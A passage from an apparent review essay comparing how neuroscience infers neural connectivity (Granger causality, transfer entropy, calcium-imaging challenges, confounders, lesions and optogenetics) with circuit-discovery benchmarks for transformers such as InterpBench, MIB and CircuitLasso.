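They explain the poor match with synaptic strength differently. Granger causality measures the whole effect of one neuron on another, which depends on the receiving neuron as well as the synapse. A strong synapse onto an unresponsive neuron can have the same effect as a weak synapse onto an excitable one, and the 84 models varied in both respects. In the tests with noise and simple neurons, stronger coupling did produce higher Granger causality. Many tests of connectivity methods use such simple neurons, so an estimate may appear to reflect synaptic strength in those tests when it may not in real neurons.

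Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) offered another explanation for the false link in a commentary published soon afterwards, *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*. They attribute it to the circuit's ability to keep working when parts of it are disturbed. They argue that such a circuit doesn't depend on any single connection, so its activity is a poor guide to which connections exist. They expect the problem to be worse in vertebrates, whose circuits contain spare neurons.

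Kispersky's explanation requires only a regular rhythm. A pacemaker with two followers would produce the same false link even if cutting any one connection stopped the rhythm. The experiments fit this explanation better, since they compared regular with less regular firing and did not vary fault tolerance. But Srinivasan and Stevens's idea fits the result on synaptic strength better. Kispersky's team also suggests that differences in the neurons can compensate for differences in the synapses, so networks with very different synapses could produce much the same rhythm.

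### Later methods that got the circuit right

Gerhard and colleagues later fitted a model of individual spikes and ranked the links by the size of each fitted influence. The absent link came last in four animals. Both changes from the earlier analysis were necessary, since they tried all four combinations of model and measure and only this one gave a ranking consistent with the known wiring.

For each pair of neurons, the model fits a curve showing how a spike in one changes the other's chance of firing over the next 100 milliseconds. The coupling strength is the net area under that curve. The model gave a low strength to the synapse from LP to PY, the only one of the five synapses that physiologists class as weak. It also found a small coupling from PY to PD. When the team deleted that coupling from the fitted model and ran it as a simulation, the rhythm continued.

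This success is limited evidence for the method. The threshold relied on prior knowledge that researchers often lack for an unfamiliar circuit. Only one of the circuit's six possible links is absent, so a random ranking would put it last one time in six. The four animals also all have the same wiring.

Firing order may also have helped. Three of the couplings run against the order of firing, and the model rated them as strongly inhibitory because the receiving neuron never fired in the 100 milliseconds after the sender. All three synapses happen to exist in the crab. If a circuit had the same firing order but lacked one of these synapses, the model might infer it anyway from the same silence.

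Transfer entropy, a close relative of Granger causality, has since succeeded on a simulated version of the circuit. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* (Shorten, Spinney and Lizier, 2021) changed two parts of the usual procedure, including the estimator. The standard estimator divides time into bins and records whether each neuron fired in each one. Short bins preserve the timing of spikes, but every extra bin doubles the number of possible histories. Ten one-millisecond bins for each of two neurons allow about a million combinations but cover only 10 milliseconds. The new estimator describes a neuron's history by the intervals between its spikes, so it can capture both fast and slow effects.

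The second change replaced the usual significance test, which shifts the sending neuron's record in time and checks whether the real estimate is higher than the shifted ones. Shifting destroys every relationship between the two neurons, including one that exists only because both follow the same rhythm, so a shared rhythm can pass as a link. The new test swaps pieces of the sender's history only between moments when the other neurons' recent activity was similar. A link then passes only if the sender adds something that the other neurons' activity doesn't already explain.

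With both changes, the method distinguished real from absent links in the simulated circuit, while the standard procedure did not. Shorten and colleagues chose ideal conditions for the test, with every neuron recorded and plenty of data. Success on the crab recordings would be stronger evidence.

### How natural the test transformers are

The irregular model neurons had the crab's wiring but not its activity. Similarly, a transformer compiled with Tracr runs the intended program, but most of its weights and activations are zero. Gupta and colleagues point out that its variables also never share directions in the residual stream, and that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. They warn that researchers can't use such models to tune discovery methods.

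To test whether its models are more realistic than compiled ones, InterpBench trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks without specifying a circuit and used them as the natural standard. For the program that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, it compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix. The KL divergence from the ordinary model, which would be zero for a perfect match, was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model.

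InterpBench also compared circuit discovery results across the models. The researchers ran ACDC at many thresholds, replaced the activations of the components it rejected with their averages, and measured the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary models' results averaged 0.80 for the InterpBench models and 0.57 for the compiled ones. ACDC also tended to find the circuit more easily in a compiled model than in the InterpBench version.

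This is good evidence that InterpBench improves on Tracr, but it doesn't show that the models work as natural ones do. A histogram of weights doesn't show how the weights are arranged. Models trained with the older, less strict procedure scored even closer to the ordinary ones, at 0.12 for the weights and 0.86 for the response to ACDC, although components outside their intended circuits affect the output. The differences in score are too small to mean much, but the scores show that a model can pass both checks without following its specified circuit.

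The ordinary transformers in these comparisons were also tiny and trained on a single toy task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. A language model also rescales the residual stream before each component reads from it, and Tan and colleagues note that the InterpBench models lack this normalisation step.

The difference is clearest on the task of naming indirect objects. Gupta and colleagues swapped one component's activation at a time and counted how often the output changed. In the InterpBench model, swapping the median circuit component changed the output 99% of the time, while swapping components outside the circuit almost never did. In GPT-2 small, the median was 1.4% for components in the circuit researchers had found by hand and 0.8% for the others. These figures leave out the first MLP block, which those researchers had not studied. Swapping its activation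 changed the output nearly every time.

Part of this gap is expected, because GPT-2 small has many more components across which the computation can be spread, and the circuit found by hand may be wrong in places. But a method that easily separates 99% from zero may not reliably separate 1.4% from 0.8%.

### Whether rankings carry over to language models

A benchmark made of artificial circuits could still be useful if the methods that do best on it also do best on ordinary models. *MIB* allows a direct comparison because it tests the same methods on one model with a known circuit and on several language models. The known circuit is for naming indirect objects, so the task can be held constant across the models.

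The table below gives the results for that task. For the known circuit, the score is the area under the ROC curve for edges, where higher is better. The correct circuits in the language models are unknown, so their score is the circuit–model distance (CMD), where lower is better. EAP normally replaces an edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt, but one version uses an average. One version of EAP-IG moves gradually between the two prompts' inputs, and the other moves between their internal activations. Information flow routes makes no interventions and keeps an edge if the sender's output is similar to the receiver's input. Uniform gradient sampling trains a mask.

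| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
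| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Patching every edge separately did worse than random scores on the known circuit but had the best result on GPT-2 small. The information flow routes method matched one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but was barely better than random on Qwen-2.5.

*MIB* reports scores on all three models for ten methods, including two that score whole components. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the methods rank in the same order on two models, and 0 would mean no relationship. Between the known circuit and GPT-2 small, the correlation is about −0.03, or 0.35 if the method that patches every edge separately is excluded. Between the known circuit and Qwen-2.5, it is 0.65. Between the two language models, it is a moderate 0.47. With so few methods these figures are rough, but they suggest that a ranking can change almost as much from one language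 model to another as from a known circuit to a language model.

The comparison also changes both the model and the score. Recovering the true edges and preserving behaviour are different goals, so some of the disagreement would probably remain even if the known circuit were perfectly realistic. The CMD also favours methods that use corrupted values, because the benchmark uses the same replacement when it scores a circuit. This may be why EAP with average values did well on the known circuit and poorly on GPT-2 small.

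Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The results for separate patching count against this, at least for a small language model. They are weak evidence on their own, because *MIB* used fewer examples for this slow method and had only one known circuit.

The comparison between EAP and EAP-IG gives a second reason for doubt. On InterpBench's 16 main models, a randomly chosen EAP-IG score beat a randomly chosen EAP score 89% of the time. On *MIB*'s 11 combinations of language model and task, the inputs version of EAP-IG had a better CMD than EAP in four, an equal CMD in four and a worse CMD in three. This fits the earlier suggestion that EAP scored low on InterpBench partly because those models have very small gradients.

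### Weight-sparse transformers

One compromise is to let a model learn its own circuits from text but force it to keep them simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models with most weights forced to zero, so each component could depend on only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those pruned from ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well.

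The circuit could do the task without the rest of the model, so it was sufficient. Ablating only the circuit severely reduced performance, so it was also necessary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines nonzero weights one at a time and reports that a substantial fraction can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

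These circuits are known in a weaker sense than those in InterpBench, which were specified in advance. Researchers found these by pruning and confirmed them by ablation, so scoring another discovery method against them would measure its agreement with the pruning method. The crab circuit is also known from experiments, but physiologists used deletions and recordings from inside cells, which are very different from the statistical methods being tested. Pruning and ablation are much closer to circuit discovery methods and could share their errors. Because the circuits are small, however, a person can read the remaining weights and check whether the proposed algorithm makes sense.

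Weight-sparse models are also unusual because, like compiled transformers, they have mostly zero weights, and their activations become sparser as their weights do. To connect them with ordinary models, the OpenAI researchers trained some of them together with "bridges", linear maps that convert between the activations of the sparse model and those of an existing dense one. A mixture of sparse and dense layers can then still predict text well, so researchers can test whether changing something in the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one. However, good predictions through a bridge don't by themselves show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

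### Simulated data that give away the answer

Unrealistic test data can also make a method look too good. Jason Smith and colleagues objected to NetSim because a simulator contains only the kinds of interaction its designers put in. It can also contain unintended clues that a method can use to score well.

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021), Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald found such a clue in the data that researchers commonly use to test causal discovery algorithms. These tests generate a random network of one-way links with no loops. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that act on it, plus noise. If A acts on B with weight $w$, then

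$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(N_B)$$

where $N_B$ is the noise in B. Variance therefore tends to build up along a chain of causes. If A has a variance of 1, every weight is 1.2 and each noise term has a variance of 1, then B has a variance of 2.44, and the next variable, C, has a variance of 4.51. Sorting the three variables by variance gives their causal order.

Reisach's team measured this effect with what they call varsortability, the fraction of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance recovers the whole causal order, and 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the order. With typical choices of weights and noise, average varsortability was above 0.94.

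They then wrote a deliberately simple algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which earlier variables act on each later one. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two respected algorithms whose results on simulated data had seemed surprisingly good. When they rescaled every variable to have a variance of 1, the simple algorithm did no better than guessing the order, and the algorithms that had relied on variance did far worse than before. In real data on protein signalling, varsortability was only 0.57, and no algorithm had a consistent advantage.

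Rescaling doesn't remove every clue to a chain's direction. In the example above, the correlation is 0.77 between A and B and 0.88 between B and C. Correlations tend to rise along a chain because the noise added at each step becomes a smaller share of the total variance. As explained earlier, the correlations alone fit a chain in either direction equally well. But someone who knows that the simulator draws all its weights and noise from the same distributions can guess that the chain runs towards the stronger correlations and be right more than half the time. The weights and noise in a real system may not follow that pattern, so the same guess may not work there.

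Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting varsortability for every simulated benchmark and including the simple algorithm, which sorts variables by variance, as a baseline. If it does as well as a sophisticated method, the benchmark hasn't shown that the sophistication is useful.

### Whether learned methods could use similar clues

In a transformer, the order of the layers already gives the direction of every edge, so variance adds no information about causal order. The concern is that a constructed circuit might contain a clue to which components belong to it. A method trained on constructed circuits would be especially likely to learn this clue, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the right answer.

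The way InterpBench trains its models may give a clue to which components belong to the circuit, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. Gupta and colleagues note that the strict loss makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A component whose activation changes between the clean and corrupted prompts therefore probably belongs to the circuit, regardless of how the rest of the model uses it. The same rule would often fail in a language model, where components that don't matter to the task may still respond to the change of prompt because they serve other purposes.

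Graph Circuit Learning, the method that Tan and colleagues trained on known circuits, receives both activations for every edge, so it has the information it would need to learn this rule. It also receives the gradients, which are legitimate evidence of whether an edge affects the output. Without message passing, it scored each edge mostly from that edge's own features, and its median AUROC was still 0.926. It could have reached that score by using legitimate evidence, this rule, or both.

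Tan and colleagues' steps against near-duplicates stop the method from succeeding by memorising a particular circuit. Those steps wouldn't remove a clue that the training procedure leaves in every model, because the same procedure produced the models in both the training and test sets. The team limits its conclusions to constructed models and leaves language models to future work. The largest graph in its training set has 262 edges, under 1% of the number in ACDC's graph of GPT-2 small.

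A baseline like the one for variance would test this concern by ranking edges only by how much the sending component's activation changes between the two prompts. If it came close to the trained method on InterpBench, those changes alone would reveal much of the circuit. Tan and colleagues don't report such a baseline. Weight-sparse language models would be a useful second test for Graph Circuit Learning, because their training doesn't hold the components outside a circuit constant.

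## Errors from shared inputs and unobserved causes

In most of the tests described so far, the method received a signal from every unit in the network. Recordings from a real brain miss most of its neurons. Any unrecorded neuron can be a confounder, a common cause of two recorded neurons that makes them look linked when neither acts on the other.

Suppose a hidden unit Z drives X and Y, and each correlates with Z at 0.7. If the relations are linear and X and Y share nothing else, they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Partial correlation can't remove this false link, because the researcher has no recording of Z.

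Granger causality can also give the false link a direction. Suppose the signal from Z takes one time step to reach X and two to reach Y, and Z's values are independent from one step to the next. The past of X then helps to predict Y, because X has already received the signal that Y is about to receive. If Y has a variance of 1, adding the past of X lowers the prediction error to 1 − 0.49² = 0.76. The Granger causality is therefore ln(1/0.76), or about 0.27, from X to Y and zero from Y to X.

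### Neurons that burst together

Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues (2012), in *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals*, studied a shared cause that affects a whole network at once. They simulated cultures, the networks that brain cells form after researchers separate them and grow them in a dish. Each simulation produced an hour of activity from about 100 excitatory neurons. They then converted the spikes into calcium imaging signals, which imitate the glow of a dye that lights up when a neuron fires. A typical camera takes frames about ten times too slowly to follow the firing.

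Cultures alternate between quiet periods, when scattered neurons fire irregularly, and bursts, when many fire almost together. During a burst, the whole network's activity drives each neuron. The team measured links with transfer entropy, which compares two neurons at a time. The rest of the network was therefore a hidden cause in each comparison, even though the simulated camera had recorded it.

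To see how much the bursts mattered, the team divided the recording into seven ranges by the average brightness of all the neurons. They scored each range by the percentage of real links found at a threshold that also accepted 10% of the absent links, so guessing would score 10%. The dimmest range scored about 70% and the next three about 45%. The two brightest ranges, which came from full bursts, scored 10%.

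The dimmest range also contained far more data than the brightest. When the team used the same number of time points from each range, the second-dimmest did best, while the dimmest fell almost to chance because its weak signals were mostly noise. The full bursts still scored 10%, so a shortage of data doesn't explain their low score.

The team therefore analysed only the time points below a brightness cut-off, which kept most of the data and excluded the bursts. They also counted events in the same frame as possible influences, because the camera was too slow to show which came first. With both changes, the method found up to 75% of the real links at a 10% false positive rate in networks whose clusters were spread across the dish. It typically found 60% in networks where neurons connected mainly to their neighbours. Transfer entropy without either change did worse than guessing.

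Average brightness is a good proxy for a cause that affects every neuron, but it reveals little about an input that only two neurons share. In one network of neighbouring connections, the method drew a false link between about 20% of the pairs of unconnected neurons that received input from the same third neuron.

For comparison, the whole reconstruction contained about 400 false links, out of roughly 9,000 directed links that could have been false. Counting both directions, the method would falsely link a randomly chosen unconnected pair at most about 9% of the time. Sharing an input therefore seems to have at least doubled the risk of a false link. Some of the increase may come from scattered light, which the simulation included. Light from one neuron spills into the signals of its neighbours, and neurons with a shared input in this network tend to be close together.

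These errors can also make a network look more clustered than it is. When one neuron drives two others, a false link between those two completes a triangle. Plain correlation consistently overestimated clustering in the networks with spread-out clusters.

Chambers, Levy and colleagues (2018) compared seven measures of pairwise connection on simulated networks in *Ensemble stacking mitigates biases in inference of synaptic connectivity*. The measures identified different subsets of the links, and each distorted clustering and two-way connections differently. A weighted combination found more links than the best single measure and represented the network's structure more accurately. Combining methods can cancel errors that differ between them, but if a hidden input causes the same error in all seven, the combination will be wrong too.

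### The 2014 connectomics challenge

A public contest then used the same simulator on larger networks, and 143 teams entered, according to the organisers' page, *Neural Connectomics Challenge #1*. *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (Sutera, Joly and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning method and the data. Each network had 1,000 neurons and about 15,000 links, or 1.5% of those possible, and each neuron's signal had 179,500 time points.

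The winning team first cleaned the signals. They smoothed each one, took the change from one frame to the next, and set small or negative changes to zero. They then gave less weight to spikes that occurred while the rest of the network was active. In the simplified version of the method, if $x_i$ is a neuron's cleaned signal at one time point, its new value is

$$(x_i + 1)^{\,1 + 1/\sum_j x_j}$$

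where the sum runs over all the neurons. A silent neuron always gets a value of 1. Suppose another neuron has a signal of 0.2. If the total across the network is 0.4, its value becomes 1.89, well above that of a silent neuron. If the total is 20, it becomes only 1.21. A spike during a burst therefore has much less influence on the result than the same spike in a quiet period.

Finally, the team calculated the partial correlation between every pair of neurons. The table gives scores averaged over four of the challenge networks. The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be about 0.015 for a random ranking.

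| Method | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, raw signals | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Partial correlation, cleaned signals | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| The same, with less weight on busy periods | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Full winning method | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Plain correlation, cleaned and reweighted signals | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Transfer entropy as used by the organisers | 0.89 | 0.17 |

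Partial correlation more than doubled the precision–recall score of plain correlation. Giving less weight to busy periods helped much less, probably because partial correlation had already subtracted most of the shared activity. It could do this because the data included every neuron. A real recording would miss many of the neurons responsible for the shared activity, so partial correlation would probably lose some of its advantage.

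The contest also barely tested direction, which made the task easier. Partial correlation ignores direction, but Sutera and colleagues calculate that a method with this limitation would still have an area under the ROC curve of 0.995 on one of the networks if it found every connected pair. They add that their fully tuned method "clearly overfits the simulator", and expect the simpler version to do equally well on new data.

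### Separating a stimulus from other neurons

A hidden cause can also distort the estimated strength of real influences. Neuroscientists often want to know how much a neuron's activity depends on a stimulus (tuning) and how much it depends on other recorded neurons (coupling). Earlier studies that estimated both together found that coupling mattered much more. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, tested whether the model-fitting method alone could produce that result.

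For a neuron $y$, one other recorded neuron $w$, a stimulus $x$ and a hidden input $z$, their basic model reduces to

$$y = a\,w + b\,x + l\,z + \text{noise}$$

Here $a$ is the coupling, $b$ is the tuning and $l$ is the strength of the hidden input. Suppose that $w$ and $y$ don't affect each other, and that each equals the stimulus plus the hidden input plus its own noise. The stimulus, the hidden input and both noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with a variance of 1. The true coupling is then 0 and the true tuning is 1. But the equation

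$$y = 0.5\,w + 0.5\,x + \text{noise}$$

fits the recorded data exactly as well, if its noise has a variance of 1.5. A regression that leaves out the hidden input will return this second equation, which halves the tuning and invents a coupling.

Adding a hidden term to the model doesn't solve the problem, because both explanations still fit equally well. The model is non-identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions don't determine a single answer. Repeated fits may not reveal this. When Sachdeva and colleagues started the fitting procedure from 30 different points, the results clustered around the same wrong answer, with too much coupling and too little tuning, so agreement between fits is poor evidence that a model is correct.

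The fits had converged to the solution that attributed as much variation as possible to the neuron's own noise. In the example above, that is the second equation, whose noise has a variance of 1.5 instead of 1. In that solution, the hidden input has no direct effect on $y$, so the model with a hidden term gives the same estimates as the model without one.

The remedy is to decide which parameters are zero before estimating the rest. In the example, a researcher who knows that the coupling is zero can rule out the second equation. The team proved that choosing the zeros in advance makes the answer unique in their basic model if there are at least as many zero parameters as hidden factors and if the effects of those factors on the other neurons meet a technical condition.

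In simulations of the basic model, the errors almost disappeared when the team supplied the true list of zero parameters. When they inferred the list from the data, the errors were slightly larger but still much smaller than those of a model with no hidden term. Adding a hidden term without selecting which parameters were zero made almost no difference, and penalising large parameters during the fit did not fix the errors either. The errors were harder to correct in a version of the model that followed activity over time, because an inferred list removed the errors in tuning but not those in coupling.

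The team also applied the basic model to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and the auditory cortex of rats. Selecting parameters and including a hidden term increased the estimated tuning, as the simulations predicted, although coupling remained the largest influence. The coupling estimates also grew, which the simulations had not predicted. The team suggests this happened because the real neurons had both positive and negative correlations, while the simulated neurons had only positive ones. Nobody knows the true tuning and coupling of the real neurons, so the recordings can't show whether the new estimates are more accurate.

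### Hidden causes in a fully recorded model

Researchers can record every neuron in a transformer, but their analysis can still leave out components. Suppose an early component Z writes to the residual stream, and X and Y read its output in later layers. If the analysis covers X and Y but not Z, researchers can mistake the correlation Z causes for a connection between X and Y, just as neuroscientists can when a shared input is unrecorded. As described earlier, the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder can have the same effect.

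The prompts are another common cause, because every activation depends on them. Suppose that, in a test of whether a model matches verbs to their subjects, every singular subject is a person and every plural subject is an object, such as "The teacher" and "The chairs". If one component responds to whether the subject is a person and a later one responds only to whether it is singular, their activities are perfectly correlated even if the later component never uses the earlier one's output. If the two properties matched in only 90% of the prompts, with singular and plural subjects equally common, the correlation would still be about 0.8.

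More prompts from the same template would leave that correlation unchanged. To separate the properties, the researcher needs subjects such as "The teachers" and "The chair". This is easier than finding a missing neuron in a brain, because the researcher can write the prompts. But the researcher first has to notice that the two properties vary together, which is harder when the prompts come from ordinary text.

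### CircuitLasso as a test case

CircuitLasso is a useful test of how much this matters because it infers circuits from activations alone. If each row of $X$ holds one unit's activations over many prompts, the method looks for a matrix of weights $A$ that minimises

$$\|X - A^\top X\|^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

The first term is the regression's prediction error, and the second is the penalty on its weights. A nonzero weight $A_{ij}$ is an edge from unit $i$ to unit $j$.

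The usual causal interpretation of such a regression requires causal sufficiency, meaning that the analysis includes every common cause of the units it covers. Yin and colleagues write that this holds only approximately in a transformer, because of autoencoder error and because the residual stream carries information past the units in the analysis. They therefore describe the result as a "dependency skeleton", a map of the strongest dependencies among the included units, and don't claim to recover a complete causal graph.

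Yin and colleagues also reject the standard account of noise, which treats the part of a unit's activity that the regression can't explain as random and, in many cases, independent of the unit's causes. A transformer produces identical activations whenever it receives the same prompt, so they interpret the unexplained part as the error from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear system.

A transformer's lack of noise can make causes harder to separate. In a brain, X's own random fluctuations help show whether Y follows X or their common cause Z. In a transformer, if X is exactly twice Z on every prompt tested, a regression can't show which of the two Y depends on, even when the researcher has recorded both. Rerunning the same prompts adds no information, so the researcher needs prompts where X isn't twice Z.

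The fixed order of the layers determines the direction of an edge, but an unobserved common cause can still produce a false edge. Suppose Z in layer 1 affects both X in layer 2 and Y in layer 3. If the analysis leaves out Z, the regression can produce an edge from X to Y even when X has no effect on Y. The layer order then gives that edge a direction, just as timing did in the Granger example.

The penalty on weights offers only limited protection against false edges. Yin and colleagues argue that it makes the map conservative by removing weak dependencies. Suppose all the units have a variance of 1 and correlate with Z as in the opening example, so the false edge has a weight of 0.49 before the penalty. If an unrelated real edge has a weight of 0.3, increasing the penalty will delete the real edge first.

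A stricter penalty can also create the errors it is meant to prevent. Sachdeva and colleagues consider wrongly excluding a parameter worse than wrongly including one, because an excluded real influence becomes another unobserved cause, while the estimate for an unnecessary parameter may be close to zero. For edges in a circuit, Yin and colleagues consider wrong inclusion worse. The two positions are compatible if a researcher includes many units while estimating the weights and applies a strict threshold only afterwards.

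Combining different sets of prompts can also create a false link between components. On InterpBench, Yin and colleagues put the clean and corrupted prompts into one data set. Suppose two components have a variance of 1 and no correlation within either set, but both average 1 on the clean prompts and −1 on the corrupted ones. In the combined data they correlate at 0.5. Subtracting each set's average would remove this correlation, as it did when researchers combined brain scans from different people, but it would also remove the difference that the prompts were meant to reveal. Where possible, it is better to include the earlier components that cause the shift.

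Yin and colleagues analysed autoencoder features in GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from a test of grammar. They found an edge from a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self". They call this edge a spurious correlation and suggest that it arose because the two concepts often occurred in the same sentences.

In principle, a common cause in an earlier layer shouldn't have produced this edge, because the features came from the output of each transformer block, which contains everything the next block receives. But the autoencoder reproduces that output imperfectly, and the team averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, which discards where it was active. Either step could have allowed a common cause to produce the edge. Patching the edge would show whether the model uses it.

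### What patching removes

Patching the edge from X to Y has no effect if Y doesn't use the output of X, so the false edge disappears even if the analysis never included Z. In the same way, patching would show that the component for singular subjects doesn't use the output of the component for people. Neuroscientists can stimulate chosen neurons with light for a similar purpose, although that method has its own confounds.

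Patching a whole component can show that it has a causal effect on Y, but not that the two share a direct edge, because the component's output may reach Y through other components. Gradient-based methods such as EAP also avoid the common-cause error, because they calculate the gradient through the model's actual connections.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how much information about interventions is missing from activations alone. For autoencoder features from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they predicted how ablating one feature would change the model's output, once from a linear regression of the output on that feature's activation and once from the gradient. Among ablations that had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the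 regression.

Part of the gap is omitted-variable error, since the regression attributes to a feature the effects of other activity that varies with it. The regression also used only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that was active only earlier in the prompt. This may be why it did worse than a coin toss. CircuitLasso fits many features together, so these percentages don't measure its accuracy.

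To illustrate the difference, Guo and colleagues chose an example in which a model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Patching doesn't remove confounding between properties of the prompts. If the clean prompt begins "The teacher" and the corrupted one "The chairs", swapping a component's activation may change information about both grammatical number and whether the subject is a person, so an effect on the verb doesn't show which was responsible. Replacing "teacher" with "teachers" changes only the number, so it gives a cleaner test.

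The template can also affect which circuit a researcher finds. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that the circuits for individual prompts depended on the template in several tasks. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clearly separate groups. A circuit from a single template may therefore describe only how the model handles that sentence pattern, even if every edge in it is real.

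Mixing templates avoids relying on one pattern but can combine circuits that the model uses separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks that a model handles through distinct mechanisms, and existing discovery methods returned a single circuit for both. The paper proposes grouping prompts that the model processes in similar ways, then finding a circuit for each group. Stetter and colleagues similarly separated quiet periods from bursts, but they could check their cut-off against the true wiring. Researchers who group prompts for an ordinary language model have no known circuits to check the groups against.

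## Interventions that change the rest of the system

Patching an edge tests the connection directly, so a shared cause can't create a false link. But a patch also changes what later parts of the network receive, and their response becomes part of the measured effect. An intervention can therefore make a component look more or less important than it is.

### Silencing a brain region and destroying it

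Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared the effects of silencing a brain region temporarily, using muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, and destroying it permanently. If a behaviour needs a computation that the region performs, both interventions should disrupt the behaviour.

One of the behaviours was zebra finch song. A region called Nif sends excitatory input to another called HVC, which neuroscientists believe generates the song's timing. When the team injected muscimol into Nif in five birds, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into the variable, unstructured sounds of a young bird just starting to learn. Injections slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not spread to HVC. When the team destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds started singing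 again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before.

The lesions show that a bird can sing normally without Nif, although someone who had only silenced it would have concluded that it helps to produce the song. Practice can't explain the recovery, because the birds had not sung in the meantime.

To see what happened during those two days, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds with successful lesions, HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply, then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third. Birds that lost more of Nif had larger changes in HVC.

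Silencing Nif therefore seems to have disrupted the song by depriving HVC of input it had adapted to. Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain of neurons, each exciting the next. Without input from Nif, many of the model neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, so activity slowed or stopped partway along the chain. When the team let the neurons adjust their own excitability, the chain worked again. The model predicted that, just after a lesion, songs would be slower and more often cut short, and the recordings confirmed both. The team accepts that other mechanisms could explain the recovery.

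They found the same pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely impaired the skill in five rats, although earlier work had shown that the skill survives lesions there. One rat that had both procedures performed badly after the drug but normally ten days after a lesion.

Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in the adult song permissive. HVC can't work properly right after losing Nif's input, but that input carries no information the song needs. An instructive region would supply information or computation that the bird couldn't get elsewhere.

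The effect may also depend on how long the disturbance lasts. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that using light to act on Nif's connections to HVC changed HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds. But 200-millisecond flashes during singing did not measurably alter the song in four birds. The method differed from muscimol in other ways, so duration may not be the only reason the results differed.

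Ablating part of a transformer is more like silencing Nif than destroying it. The weights stay fixed during the test, so later components never adjust to the missing input, and a component with a permissive role will look essential every time the researcher repeats the run.

### Stimulating several neurons at once

Stimulation causes a different error when it reaches more neurons than the researcher intended. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, simulated this for optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light. In their simplest network, each flash stimulated neurons A and B, but only B connected to a third neuron, C. Since A and B tended to fire together, C tended to fire just after A. Cross-correlation and ordinary regression both returned a false link from A to C.

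Confining the light's effect to nearby neurons is difficult. The light's intensity falls with distance, but the number of neurons at a given distance grows with the square of that distance, and the current that light produces in a neuron falls more slowly than the light itself. The team calculated that if the light-sensitive neurons are densely packed, a flash causes more total activation half a millimetre from the fibre than a tenth of a millimetre away.

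Their correction uses an instrumental variable, something that changes whether A fires but has no other connection with C. They chose the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike in which a neuron can't fire again. If A happens to have fired just before a flash, the flash can't make it fire, but it stimulates B as usual. Let $Z$ be 1 if the stimulated neuron has just fired and 0 if not, $X$ be 1 if it fires in response to the flash, and $Y$ be 1 if C fires next. The estimated influence on C is

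$$\hat\beta = \frac{E[Y\mid Z=0]-E[Y\mid Z=1]}{E[X\mid Z=0]-E[X\mid Z=1]}$$

Suppose a flash makes neuron A or B fire 80% of the time when that neuron is ready, and never when it is refractory. If C fires after 30% of flashes whether or not A was ready, the estimated effect of A on C is (0.30 − 0.30)/0.8, or zero. If C fires after 30% of flashes when B was ready and 6% when it wasn't, the estimated effect of B on C is (0.30 − 0.06)/0.8, or 0.3.

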